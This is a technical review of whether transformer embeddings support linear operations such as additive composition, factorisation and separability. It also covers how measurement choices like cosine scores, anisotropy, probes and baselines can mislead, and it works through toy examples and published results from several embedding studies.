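# Linear structure in transformer embeddings, and how architecture and training objectives shape it

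## What would it mean for an embedding space to support linear operations?

An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that a model assigns to a piece of text or an image. Models learn their embeddings from data, and items with related meanings usually have vectors that point in similar directions. Search systems therefore compare a query with a document using the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

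Linear structure is a stronger property than similarity because it requires sums and differences of embeddings to carry meaning too. The vector for "red" plus the vector for "ball" might land near the vector for "red ball", or the difference between "man" and "woman" might match the difference between "king" and "queen". Researchers found regularities of this kind in the word vectors of the early 2010s. Almost all current language models are transformers, a more complicated design that dates from 2017, and it is not obvious that their embeddings behave the same way. This is hard to settle partly because "linear" has at least five meanings here, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

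### From tokens to a single vector

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every position in the text and adds it to the vector already there:

h(new) = h(old) + update

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Part of the update comes from a feed-forward network, which handles each position separately. The rest comes from attention, the only step that moves information between positions. For position i, attention computes a weight aᵢⱼ for each position j and outputs the sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼVhⱼ, where V is a learned matrix. The weights are positive, sum to one, and depend on how well the vectors at i and j match.

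A causal mask sets the attention weights from each token to later tokens to zero. In "red ball", the vector at "ball" therefore depends on both words, while the vector at "red" does not depend on "ball". Autoregressive models such as Meta's Llama use a causal mask. Google's BERT (2018) is a bidirectional encoder without one, so the vector at each token depends on the words on both sides.

This yields one vector per token, but most applications use one vector per phrase or sentence. Pooling reduces the token vectors to one. Some models average them. Others take the vector at the last token, a natural choice under a causal mask because only the last position has access to the whole text. BERT places a [CLS] token at the start of every input, and users often take its final vector as the embedding of the whole text.

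Three training objectives matter for what follows. In masked language modelling, the training procedure hides some tokens and the model has to restore them from the text around them. In next-token prediction, the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the usual form as

P(y | x) = softmax(emb(x) · unemb(y))

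where x is the text so far, y is a candidate next token, unemb(y) is an output vector that the model learns for y, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. Contrastive training works on pairs that belong together, such as a question and its answer or an image and its caption. It pulls the embeddings of a pair together and pushes those of mismatched items apart. CLIP, OpenAI's model of images and captions, is the standard example.

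Contrastive training directly optimizes the pooled vector that people later add and compare. Masked and next-token training optimize token vectors for predicting tokens, and affect pooled phrase vectors only as a by-product. The training objective and the attention mask are separate choices. Causal masks usually go with next-token prediction and bidirectional attention with masked training, but engineers can add a contrastive stage to either, so comparing two named models rarely isolates the effect of the objective or the mask.

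### Five properties under one word

Additive composition relates a phrase to its words. Let u, v and w be the embeddings of "red", "ball" and "red ball". The property holds if

w ≈ αu + βv

with the same two numbers α and β for every phrase in the collection. If the weights could change from phrase to phrase, the formula would say only that w lies close to the plane through u and v. Setting both weights to 1 gives the plain sum and setting both to ½ gives the mean, and the cosine cannot tell these apart because it ignores length.

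Constant offsets relate pairs of items. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, proposed that all word pairs in a given relation differ by roughly the same vector:

king − man ≈ queen − woman

One way to answer "man is to king as woman is to what?" is to compute king − man + woman and search for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result.

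Linear factorisation concerns a whole grid of combinations. Suppose each item has k attributes, such as colour, shape and size, with values c₁ to cₖ. The embeddings factorise if

z(c₁, …, cₖ) = u₁(c₁) + … + uₖ(cₖ)

so that each value of each attribute contributes one vector, whatever the other attributes are. With n values per attribute there are nᵏ combinations but only n × k vectors to know. Ten attributes with ten values each give ten billion combinations and a hundred vectors.

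A property is linearly separable if there is a direction a and a threshold b such that a · z > b for the embedding z of every item that has the property, and a · z < b for every item that lacks it. A flat boundary then divides the two groups, but the points on each side can be arranged in any way and lie at any distance from it.

The last property, near-linear maps between successive layers, describes the network rather than the arrangement of its embeddings. A layer is nearly linear when a single matrix A and a single vector b give h′ ≈ Ah + b for all tokens, where h and h′ are the vectors at the same position before and after the layer. The residual stream makes this easier to satisfy, because a layer that makes only small updates already fits the formula with A as the identity matrix and b as zero.

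### Two colours and two objects

A grid of two colours and two objects is enough to separate most of these ideas. Suppose a model with two-dimensional embeddings gives

| | ball | cube |
|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| blue | (4, 2) | (5, 4) |

Changing red to blue adds (3, 1) for both the ball and the cube, and changing ball to cube adds (1, 2) in either colour. The four points therefore form a parallelogram, which three vectors describe completely: the red ball at (1, 1), the colour offset (3, 1) and the object offset (1, 2). We can compute the embedding of "blue cube" without having seen it, as (1, 1) + (3, 1) + (1, 2) = (5, 4).

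The choice of base point is arbitrary, so *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera et al., 2023) measures from the average of all the embeddings, here (3, 2.5). Red then contributes (−1.5, −0.5) and blue (1.5, 0.5), while ball contributes (−0.5, −1) and cube (0.5, 1). The paper calls these contributions "ideal words" and shows that averaging recovers them. For example, the contribution of red is the mean of all red items minus the overall mean. When the embeddings do not factorise exactly, the same averages give the closest set that does.

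Colour is also linearly separable in this grid. The quantity 2x − y equals 1 for both red items and 6 for both blue ones, so any threshold between 1 and 6 separates the colours. Similarly, 3y − x separates the objects, since it equals 2 for the balls and 7 for the cubes.

If "blue cube" moves to (9, 5) and the other three points stay where they are, both classifiers still work by a wide margin, since the new point scores 13 for colour and 6 for object. But the step from red to blue is now (3, 1) for balls and (7, 2) for cubes, so no base point and pair of offsets reproduces the four embeddings. The best factorised approximation is off by (1, 0.25) or (−1, −0.25) at every point. Linear separability therefore does not imply linear factorisation. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) makes the same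 point about image encoders, whose nᵏ embeddings may not reduce to n × k vectors even when linear classifiers can read every attribute correctly.

Factorisation implies separability only under certain conditions. If the colour offset equalled the object offset, "blue ball" and "red cube" would land on the same point, and no boundary could separate them by colour. For attributes with two values, it is enough that no offset is a linear combination of the others. With three or more values, this may not be enough. If small, medium and large lie in that order along a line, a single flat boundary can separate small or large from the other two, but not medium.

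Factorisation and constant offsets are equivalent when the grid contains every combination of attribute values. Trager and colleagues prove that a set of embeddings factorises if and only if the difference between any two of them does not depend on the attribute values they share. The king and queen example is a grid of two attributes, royalty and gender, so an exact analogy is an exact two-by-two factorisation.

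Exact additive composition implies factorisation, because αu and βv are then the vectors for colour and object. The converse fails because the ideal word for red is an average over red things and need not resemble the embedding of the word "red" by itself. In the grid above, a model could put the single word "red" at (7, −2) or anywhere else without disturbing the parallelogram. A test that adds the embeddings of "red" and "ball" might then predict "red ball" poorly even though the phrases factorise perfectly.

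Near-linear layers neither require nor guarantee embeddings that factorise. An exactly linear layer maps a parallelogram to a parallelogram (possibly a flattened one), so it preserves factorisation that is already present, but it cannot create factorisation unless it also discards information. A strongly non-linear stack of layers may still produce final-layer embeddings that factorise.

### Where the idea came from

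Before neural word vectors, researchers built vectors by counting which words occur near which others. To represent a phrase, they mostly averaged the vectors of its words, until Mitchell and Lapata (2008) set out the options systematically in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*. They began with a general function p = f(u, v, R, K), where p is the phrase vector, u and v are the word vectors, R is the grammatical relation between the words and K is background knowledge. Holding R fixed, ignoring K and assuming f is linear gives p = Au + Bv, where A and B are matrices. If A and B are scalar multiples of the identity matrix, this becomes the weighted sum αu + βv.

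Mitchell and Lapata illustrated the functions with invented counts over five context words. With horse = (0, 6, 2, 10, 4) and run = (1, 8, 4, 4, 0), the sum is (1, 14, 6, 14, 4), and weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give (0.6, 7.2, 3.2, 6.4, 1.6). Multiplying component by component gives (0, 48, 8, 40, 0), which keeps only the contexts that both words share. They preferred multiplication on linguistic grounds, and their experiment supported that choice. They asked 49 people to rate the similarity of short sentences in which the subject changes the sense of the verb. For example, "glow" is closer to "burn" when the subject is a fire, and closer to "beam" when it is a face. The correlation with these ratings was 0.17 for multiplication and 0.04 for plain addition, compared with 0.40 between one person's ratings and those of the others.

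Two years later Mitchell and Lapata (2010), in *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics*, stated two objections to addition that still stand. It ignores word order, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" get the same vector. It also blends its inputs, but a brown cow is not halfway between brown and a cow. Their wider experiments, however, weakened the case for multiplication. With co-occurrence counts, multiplication beat addition on adjective–noun phrases by 0.46 to 0.36. With vectors from a topic model, which describes each word by a handful of themes, addition won by 0.37 to 0.25. Topic vectors are mostly zeros, and multiplying by zero destroys information. How well addition works therefore depends on the vectors as much as on the language. This is a good reason to test it again for each new kind of model.

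The next kind came in 2013, with the vectors behind the king and queen example. A recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time, produced these vectors. The largest version correctly answered almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical analogy questions, while guessing would have answered a small fraction of one percent. Later that year, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, reported results for the skip-gram model of word2vec, a simpler method that learns word vectors by predicting nearby words. They found that adding the vectors for "Russia" and "river" gave a vector close to that of "Volga River", and they treated this as a separate kind of linear structure from the analogies. They also recognised that the meaning of some phrases, such as the newspaper name "Boston Globe", isn't a combination of the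 meanings of their words, so they gave such phrases their own vectors.

Neither regularity was as general as the famous examples suggest. Lee and colleagues point to GloVe, a rival set of word vectors, which reportedly scored 75% on one collection of analogies and below 30% on a larger one. Word vectors can also do well on one regularity and worse on the other. In *The Sum of Its Parts*, Lebret and Collobert (2015) trained word vectors explicitly to sum into phrases, by rewarding a high dot product between the average of a phrase's word vectors and the vector for each word in it. Their vectors beat GloVe and word2vec at recovering the words of a phrase from its vector. On analogies about places and family relations, they scored 43%, while GloVe vectors trained on the same text scored 75%.

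### Why a transformer need not add

In word2vec, "Russia", "river" and "Volga River" are rows of one table, and training sets each row directly. A transformer instead computes the vector for "red ball" by running the whole network on the phrase. It computes the vectors for "red" and "ball" in two more runs, one on each word alone. Additive composition in a transformer is therefore a claim about how the outputs of three separate computations relate.

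If the attention weights were constant, the feed-forward step were linear and the network did no rescaling, the output for "red ball" would be one fixed matrix times the starting vector of "red" plus another times that of "ball", possibly plus a constant. This is close to Mitchell and Lapata's general additive form. In real transformers, the attention weights depend on the words present, the feed-forward network applies a non-linear function, and normalisation rescales each vector by an amount that depends on its contents. Each of these allows "red" to contribute something different next to "ball" than next to "cross".

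Training on language can lead the network to use that freedom. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "bluetooth". Even if a model splits the word into "blue" and "tooth", its training text associates the sequence with wireless technology, so the embedding may reflect that meaning instead of the meanings of the parts. Trager and colleagues describe a tension between compositionality, which needs words to keep a stable meaning, and contextuality, which lets the surrounding text change it. Transformers owe much of their success to contextuality, so any additive structure in their embeddings has to be established by measurement.

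Nagar and colleagues tested addition on two-word compounds and adjective–noun phrases, using commercial embedding models from Google, OpenAI and Mistral, as well as BERT. Addition worked well for the commercial models and much worse for BERT. They draw three claims from this, which the rest of this report tests.

- Transformer embeddings support additive composition.
- Bidirectional architecture and masked training help to explain BERT's poorer result.
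- Objectives that promote linear separability could improve performance on tasks that need compositional understanding.

The data support the claim about addition most directly, though they come from two-word items. The BERT result could have several other explanations. Nagar and colleagues note that BERT is smaller than the other models and that its tokeniser breaks words into fragments. Pooling may also differ, because they took BERT's embedding from the [CLS] token, while the commercial models returned finished vectors through proprietary interfaces.

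The proposal about training rests on evidence about addition, but its suggested objective promotes separability. The moved blue cube showed that a space can have flat boundaries for every attribute without factorising. The two properties can even conflict. In the original grid, "red ball" and "blue cube" sum to (6, 5), and so do "blue ball" and "red cube". Any linear score therefore has the same total over both pairs, so no flat boundary can separate the two pairs. If a task depended on particular combinations of colour and shape, an objective that required such a boundary would have to push the four embeddings off their parallelogram.

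## How is additive composition measured, and when does a high score mislead?

A test of additive composition predicts the embedding of a whole from the embeddings of its parts and compares the prediction with the real embedding. The experimenter chooses some wholes and their parts, runs the model on each separately, and combines the embeddings of the parts with a formula. If the formula has adjustable parameters, the experimenter fits them on some of the wholes and predicts the embeddings of the rest. The score measures how close the predictions are to the model's embeddings of the wholes. Some choices in this procedure give high scores to embeddings that do not compose at all.

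### Choosing the parts and the formula

The parts can be words or phrases. Nagar and colleagues took 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore" from the LADEC dataset and used "book" and "store" as the parts. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, took 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a grammatically annotated collection of English text, and split each one in two according to its syntax tree. For example, "green eggs and ham" becomes "green eggs" plus "and ham".

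Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, used 2,458 requests to a dialogue system, each labelled with the concepts it mentions, such as location or film genre. These labels have no embeddings of their own, so the method has to estimate a vector for each one from the sentences. It therefore tests linear factorisation, while the other two studies test additive composition.

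The usual formulas, for parts with embeddings u and v and d coordinates each, are these:

| Formula | Predicted whole | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | u + v | none |
| Weighted sum | αu + βv | 2 |
| Elementwise product | u ∘ v | none |
| Dilation | (u·u)v + (λ − 1)(u·v)u | 1 |
| Affine map | αu + βv + b | d + 2 |
| Ridge regression | Au + Bv | 2d² |
| Small neural network | a non-linear function of u and v | depends on its layers |

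Dilation stretches v along the direction of u. For unit vectors with cosine c, it gives v + (λ − 1)cu, a weighted sum whose weight on u varies from phrase to phrase.

The elementwise product suited word counts, which are never negative. Transformer embeddings have negative coordinates, and two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. If all the embeddings share one large negative coordinate, that coordinate always has the wrong sign in the product. This may be why Nagar and colleagues found a mean cosine of −0.61 for the product of BERT embeddings.

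Ridge regression fits two full matrices, A and B, with a penalty on large entries to limit overfitting. Its success supports linear factorisation, since Au depends only on the first word and Bv only on the second, but it does not establish additive composition, because A and B can rotate and rescale the word vectors. With 768 coordinates, the matrices contain about 1.2 million numbers. Nagar and colleagues' neural network, with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, has fewer than half as many, and it computes every prediction from the 128 values in its last hidden layer. The network did no better than ridge regression, but because of this bottleneck, the result is weak evidence that composition is linear.

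### What each score measures

Most studies report the cosine between the predicted and the real embedding. A prediction that is twice too long still scores 1. Liu and Neubig use the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine, to compute a tree reconstruction error:

error = minimum over f of the average of d(r(x), f(r(a), r(b)))

Here r(x) is the embedding of a phrase x with parts a and b, d is the distance, and f ranges over the formulas the experimenter allows. The error therefore depends on which formulas are allowed as well as on the model. A flexible enough set of formulas can reduce the error to zero on the phrases used for fitting.

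The squared distance between prediction and target (the L2 loss) does reflect vector length, but it also changes with the scale of the embeddings. When Guo and colleagues tested BERT at several points in its training, the loss rose from 29 in the untrained network to 65 after 20,000 steps, even though the cosine's advantage over shuffled labels grew from almost nothing to 0.11 in the same period.

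For a factorisation, R² compares the squared errors with the spread of the embeddings around their mean z̄:

R² = 1 − Σ|z − ẑ|² / Σ|z − z̄|²

A perfect factorisation scores 1, and predicting the mean every time scores 0. The two-by-two grid with the displaced blue cube scores 0.91, although it does not factorise. But even four points placed at random score 0.67 on average, because the colour and object offsets can fit two of the three independent differences between the points. On a 25-by-25 grid, random points average only 0.08. Uselis and colleagues report 0.4 to 0.6 for image encoders, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Their scores cover only the part of the embedding space that their attribute classifiers use.

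Retrieval accuracy, or Hits@k, is the share of predictions for which the real whole is among the k nearest candidates. It depends on the number of candidates and how similar they are. Random guessing gives a Hits@5 of about 0.06 with the 90 combinations of concepts in Guo and colleagues' data, and less than 0.001 with all of LADEC. The nearest candidate can also be far from the prediction. If "red ball" is the only candidate that contains both words, "red" plus "ball" may retrieve it even when the sum is far from the embedding of "red ball".

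Canonical correlation looks for a weighted combination of the labels and a weighted combination of the embedding coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible across items:

ρ = max corr(Lp, Zq)

L holds the labels, Z holds the embeddings, and p and q are the weights. A high correlation means that some direction in the embedding space tracks the labels, but the rest of the space could still encode particular combinations in ways that no sum reproduces. A perfect correlation is also guaranteed if the embeddings have enough coordinates. Embeddings from Llama 2's smallest model have 4,096 coordinates, more than the 2,458 sentences, so even shuffled labels would give a correlation of 1. Guo and colleagues left Llama out of this measurement because of its size.

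Nagar and colleagues compare two distributions of cosines, one between predicted and real compounds and the other between random pairs of compounds. They report the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

JS(P, Q) = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M)

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M). The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum as soon as they stop overlapping, so it cannot distinguish a narrow gap from a wide one. It also has no sign, and a formula that does worse than random pairs can diverge from them just as much. For the three commercial models on LADEC, every formula except the product scores between 0.818 and 0.831. The square root of the divergence, in natural logarithms, cannot exceed √(ln 2), or about 0.833. If Nagar and colleagues used that form, which their numbers suggest, the score had almost no room left to rank the formulas.

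### How a shared direction inflates the cosine

Anisotropy is the crowding of embeddings into a narrow range of directions. Suppose every embedding is m + e, where m is a vector of length 3 that all items share and e is a vector of length 1 that belongs to one item. Each e is at right angles to m and to every other e, so no two items have anything in common except m. Every embedding has length √10, and two random ones have a cosine of

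9 / (√10 × √10) = 0.90

The sum of two embeddings is 2m + e₁ + e₂, with length √38. Its cosine with an unrelated third embedding is

18 / (√38 × √10) = 0.92

Nothing in this space composes, yet the mean cosine between sums and wholes is 0.92, which would look like strong evidence of composition. The cosine is high because addition doubles the shared component m, while the individual parts grow only by a factor of √2 because they point in different directions. Predicting m for every phrase, ignoring its words, scores even higher, at 0.95. An affine map can do this by setting both weights to zero and b to m.

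If the whole did compose, so that its individual part had length 1 and pointed along e₁ + e₂, the sum would score 0.996. The range from no relationship to perfect agreement is therefore 0.92 to 0.996. Subtracting m from every vector changes these two scores to 0 and 1, and also changes the score for random pairs to 0.

The example also shows a weakness of random pairs as a baseline for sums. All random pairs score 0.90 and all unrelated sums score 0.92, so the two distributions do not overlap and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum, even though the sums are unrelated to the wholes. A fairer baseline compares sums with the wrong wholes, such as "sea" plus "shell" with "bookstore". However, if all embeddings have the same length and every pair has the same cosine ρ, an unrelated sum scores 2ρ/√(2 + 2ρ), which is never more than 0.08 above ρ, so a wide gap between sums and random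 pairs needs another explanation.

A sum can also score well when the model ignores one of the parts. If the embedding of "red ball" were the same as that of "ball", the plain sum would score 0.97 in this space, and 0.71 after subtracting m. To check for this, Liu and Neubig also test predictions that copy one part. With RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and its equivalent of the [CLS] token, the sum and the right-hand part alone both have a mean cosine of 0.9994 with the phrase. They then divide the prediction's distance to the true phrase by the distance to a random phrase, so lower is better. The ratio is 0.42 for the sum and 0.30 for the copy, so adding the left-hand part made the prediction worse. The right-hand part is often most of the phrase, as in "in" plus "american romance".

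Embeddings in real models can be as crowded as those in the invented example above. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures crowding by the mean cosine of 10,000 random pairs and by the length of the mean embedding divided by the mean length of the embeddings. In the invented example, these equal 0.90 and about 0.95. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports mean cosines of 0.78 to 0.98 between random sentences in four Turkish encoders trained by masked language modelling. Such crowding makes raw cosines hard to compare across models. Of Nagar and colleagues' four models, BERT has the highest cosine for the plain sum on LADEC, at 0.89, but also by far the greatest overlap with random pairs.

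### Centring and whitening

Centring subtracts the mean embedding from every vector, which removes a shared component like m but not a direction along which the embeddings vary widely. Suppose that, instead of m, half the vectors contain 3g and the other half −3g, for some fixed direction g. The mean is close to zero, so centring changes almost nothing, but every pair has a cosine of 0.9 or −0.9. The average cosine over random pairs is about 0, so it does not reveal g's influence.

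Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, studied dominant directions of this kind in 19 encoders. The worst case was GPT-2, an autoregressive model with 41% of its variance in a single coordinate and a mean cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. In the nine most crowded encoders, removing the ten directions with the most variance raised the average correlation between cosines and reference similarity labels from 0.32 to 0.42. Removing ten random directions made little difference. In the other ten encoders, removing the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, probably because those directions carried useful information.

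Whitening goes further and rescales the space until every direction has the same variance:

z′ = Σ^(−1/2)(z − z̄)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Uselis and colleagues whiten before they compute R² so that a few dominant directions do not decide the score. If Σ is invertible, whitening preserves exact factorisation and flat boundaries, but it changes the angles between vectors and can amplify directions that contain mostly noise. Estimating Σ well also takes many more items than coordinates.

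Simpler corrections can have a large effect on cosine similarity. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, found a median cosine of 0.833 between the embeddings in arbitrary pairs of papers. Subtracting the mean, removing the top direction and giving each coordinate equal variance lowered the median to −0.010.

These corrections do not always help, because anisotropy is not purely a defect. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that a perfectly even space can conflict with clustering and linear classification, and suggest that crowding may partly reflect a useful compression into fewer dimensions. In their experiments, the directions that a model's activations occupied during training also received an unusually large share of the gradient, the signal that updates the model. A dominant direction may therefore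 be part of what the model learned, so scores are worth reporting both with and without it.

### Shuffled labels, untrained networks and unseen combinations

A permuted baseline shows what a method scores when the labels carry no information. Guo and colleagues assign the sets of concept labels to the wrong embeddings, refit the label vectors and predict again, 100 times. For SBERT, a contrastively trained sentence encoder, the mean cosine is 0.78 with the real labels and 0.49 with shuffled ones. For Llama the figures are 0.94 and 0.82. Llama's gap is smaller, but so is the room above its baseline. Guo and colleagues use a normalised score to compare layers and stages of training:

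(real − permuted) / (1 − permuted)

Applied to these two models, it gives 0.56 for SBERT and 0.65 for Llama, which reverses their order.

Comparing real labels with shuffled ones can show that structure is present, but not that training produced it. In Guo and colleagues' test of untrained BERT, Hits@5 was 0.44 with real labels and 0.04 with shuffled ones, and two million training steps raised it only to 0.48. The cosine was almost the same with real labels (0.9884) as with shuffled ones (0.9882), which on its own would suggest no structure. The untrained model probably scores well on Hits@5 because even a random network mixes the vectors of the words in its input. Sentences that mention the same concepts share words, so their embeddings are slightly more similar, and a ranking can reflect differences too small to change the cosine noticeably.

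Mean pooling can produce additivity in a similar way. If token vectors did not depend on context, the embedding of a phrase would be a weighted average of the embeddings of its parts, and a perfect score would show only that the model ignores context.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that untrained networks should be a standard comparison. The title refers to a 2009 experiment that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis, without a correction for the number of tests, found brain regions that appeared to respond. The paper reproduces the effect with a randomly initialised BERT, from which a simple probe predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences with better than trivial accuracy. Correcting for multiple tests removes the easy cases. In harder cases, such as the Hits@5 score above, the effect is large compared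 with chance but not compared with a random network.

A high score can also mislead if the experimenter splits sentences at random, because the same combination of concepts can appear in both the training and test sets, and a method that memorised combinations would pass. Guo and colleagues instead average the embeddings of all sentences with the same combination, hold out one combination, estimate the label vectors from the others and predict the missing average. This does test new combinations, but averaging removes whatever is particular to each sentence, so the score describes groups of sentences rather than individual ones.

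### When the probe supplies the structure

A flexible probe can find a property that the embedding does not represent in any simple form. In the original grid of colours and objects, no flat boundary separates "red ball" and "blue cube" from "blue ball" and "red cube". But the product

(2x − y − 3.5)(3y − x − 4.5)

is positive for the first pair and negative for the second. A small neural network can learn a function like this and classify all four points correctly. The embedding supplies colour and object, and the probe does the work of combining them.

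In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove an extreme version of this for causal abstraction, a method that matches a network's internal states to the variables of a simpler algorithm and checks the match by swapping states between inputs. Under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching function is unrestricted. In their experiments, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for identifying a sentence's indirect object with 100% accuracy.

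Restricting probes to linear functions helps, but it isn't enough when there are few items. In d dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of d + 1 points, unless the points are specially aligned. Nagar and colleagues' second dataset has 625 phrases (25 adjectives combined with 25 nouns), and their smallest embeddings have 768 dimensions. A linear classifier could therefore fit even random labels on those phrases perfectly, so only its accuracy on phrases outside the training set is informative.

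Control tasks measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy when identifying parts of speech. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) subtracts the selectivity of a linear probe from that of a neural network. A negative result suggests that the extra capacity went into spurious patterns.

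Selectivity can also mislead, because a word's random label depends only on which word it is, and embeddings usually encode that well. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a control task, unlike a real linguistic task, is best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its probing method reached 74% accuracy on a control task, although the paper's other tests indicated that the method itself could learn little. High control accuracy may therefore come from the embedding rather than the probe.

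Holding out whole types of item prevents this kind of memorisation. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the training and test sets for some tasks share no word sequences. The control probe's R² is then negative (worse than predicting the mean), so selectivity is higher than the real probe's score. In that case, the held-out score is easier to interpret than selectivity. The plain sum has nothing to fit, so capacity is not a problem and the main requirement is a suitable baseline.

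## Can the embedding of a phrase be predicted by adding the embeddings of its words?

In current commercial embedding models, the embedding of a two-word phrase is usually close to the sum of its words' embeddings. The main evidence comes from Nagar and colleagues, who began with the 8,956 compounds in LADEC, which include transparent words such as "bookstore" and opaque ones such as "hotdog". To get compounds unlikely to appear in any training text, they recombined the parts of these words, discarded any that already existed and randomly chose 10,000 of the rest, including "zoodough" and "widowrise". They also crossed 25 adjectives with 25 nouns to make 625 phrases, from "red ball" to "metal papaya".

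They embedded every whole and part with four models and tried six formulas, from the plain sum to ridge regression and a small neural network. The simplest formula and the best one scored as follows on LADEC. Separation is the Jensen–Shannon score against 1,000 random pairs of compounds.

| Model | Cosine, plain sum | Cosine, ridge regression | Separation, plain sum | Separation, ridge regression |
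|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.824 | 0.829 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.829 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.819 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.289 | 0.501 |

Across the three commercial models, the plain sum averages 0.772 and ridge regression averages 0.868. BERT has the highest cosines in the table but by far the weakest separation, because its embeddings are anisotropic.

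Fitting the two weights hardly improved the prediction. For the Google and Mistral models, the fitted weight on the first word was about a third larger than the weight on the second, but the cosine rose by only 0.002. For OpenAI and BERT, the cosine did not change. Dilation also gave a cosine within 0.002 of the plain sum's, and the product failed for every model.

The adjective–noun phrases gave similar results. The plain sum reached a cosine of 0.921 for Google, 0.893 for Mistral and 0.703 for OpenAI, with separations of 0.824, 0.822 and 0.779. BERT's cosine was lower than on LADEC, at 0.838, but its separation was much higher, at 0.542.

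For the 300 phrases that contain a colour, Nagar and colleagues also compared the sum with paraphrases. This is a harder test than random pairs, because the paraphrases mean the same thing as the phrase. With the Google and Mistral models, the embedding of "red ball" was most similar to that of "red-colored ball". The sum of "red" and "ball" came second, ahead of the sentences "ball is red-colored" and "color of ball is red", and either word alone scored lowest. With OpenAI's model, the sum did about as well as the two sentences.

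### A measure with no room left

Ridge regression has the best separation for every model, but among the commercial models it beats the plain sum by only 0.002 to 0.011. If the scores are square roots of the divergence, they are too close to their maximum of 0.833 to support a ranking. Nagar and colleagues describe the measure as the divergence itself, but that cannot exceed 0.693 with natural logarithms and can reach 1 with base-2 logarithms, so it would be a strange coincidence for so many scores to stop just below 0.833. The Jensen–Shannon function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the square root and uses natural logarithms by default, which would explain the scores.

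If this inference is right, squaring a score and dividing by ln 2 gives the divergence as a share of its maximum. For the plain sum on LADEC, that share is 97% to 99% for the commercial models and 12% for BERT. The gap between BERT and the others is therefore large on either scale, but the formulas can only be ranked by their cosines.

### How much does each word contribute?

A sum can score well even when the phrase embedding doesn't depend on one of the words, so the second word alone is a better baseline than random pairs. One of Nagar and colleagues' results for dilation provides this baseline. They searched values of λ from −1 to 1 and selected λ = 1 for every model, which reduces the formula to (u·u)v, a vector with the same direction as the second word's embedding.

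The embedding of the second word alone has a cosine with the compound's embedding of 0.75 for Google, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.49 for OpenAI, with separations of 0.72 to 0.75. Adding the first word's embedding raises the cosines by 0.09 to 0.12, which is good evidence that both words contribute. For BERT, the first word adds less than 0.02.

The relative influence of the words also varies from phrase to phrase. In Mistral's embeddings, "beige", "maroon", "watermelon" and "papaya" tend to dominate the phrases they appear in, while "brown", "green", "tree" and "dog" have less influence. Rarer and more specific words may have more influence, though the pattern differs in the other models. Unlike a weighted sum, ridge regression can adapt to these differences because its matrices can lengthen the contribution of one word and shorten that of another. This may explain part of its advantage.

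### Does the regression work on new compounds?

Overfitting could also explain part of that advantage. Nagar and colleagues describe an 80/20 split into training and test items only for the neural network, and the paper's ACL Anthology page has no code, so it is unclear whether they tested the regression on the same compounds they used to fit it. The risk is greatest for OpenAI's model, where the regression predicts each coordinate from 6,144 inputs with only 8,956 compounds available. That model also shows the largest gain over the plain sum, 0.158, although it had the most room to improve.

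Shen and Baayen (2026), in *Compound Interpretation Is Based on Analogy*, show how far results on new compounds can fall below results on familiar ones. They studied about 42,000 Mandarin compounds with static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. One of their two predictors, CAOSS, is a linear regression of the form Au + Bv. The other, their own CAM, predicts the embedding of a compound with parts a and b as

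½[(s(a) + d(a)) + (s(b) + d(b))]

Here s(a) is the embedding of a. The vector d(a) is the average, over all known compounds that begin with a, of the compound's embedding minus the embedding of its second part. The vector d(b) is computed in the same way from compounds that end with b.

Shen and Baayen present CAM as reasoning by analogy rather than applying a single general rule. CAM is also a linear factorisation, because the first part, a, contributes the same vector whatever the second part, b, is. The regression also produces a linear factorisation, but a more restricted one, because it must compute each first part's contribution by multiplying that part's embedding by the same matrix A.

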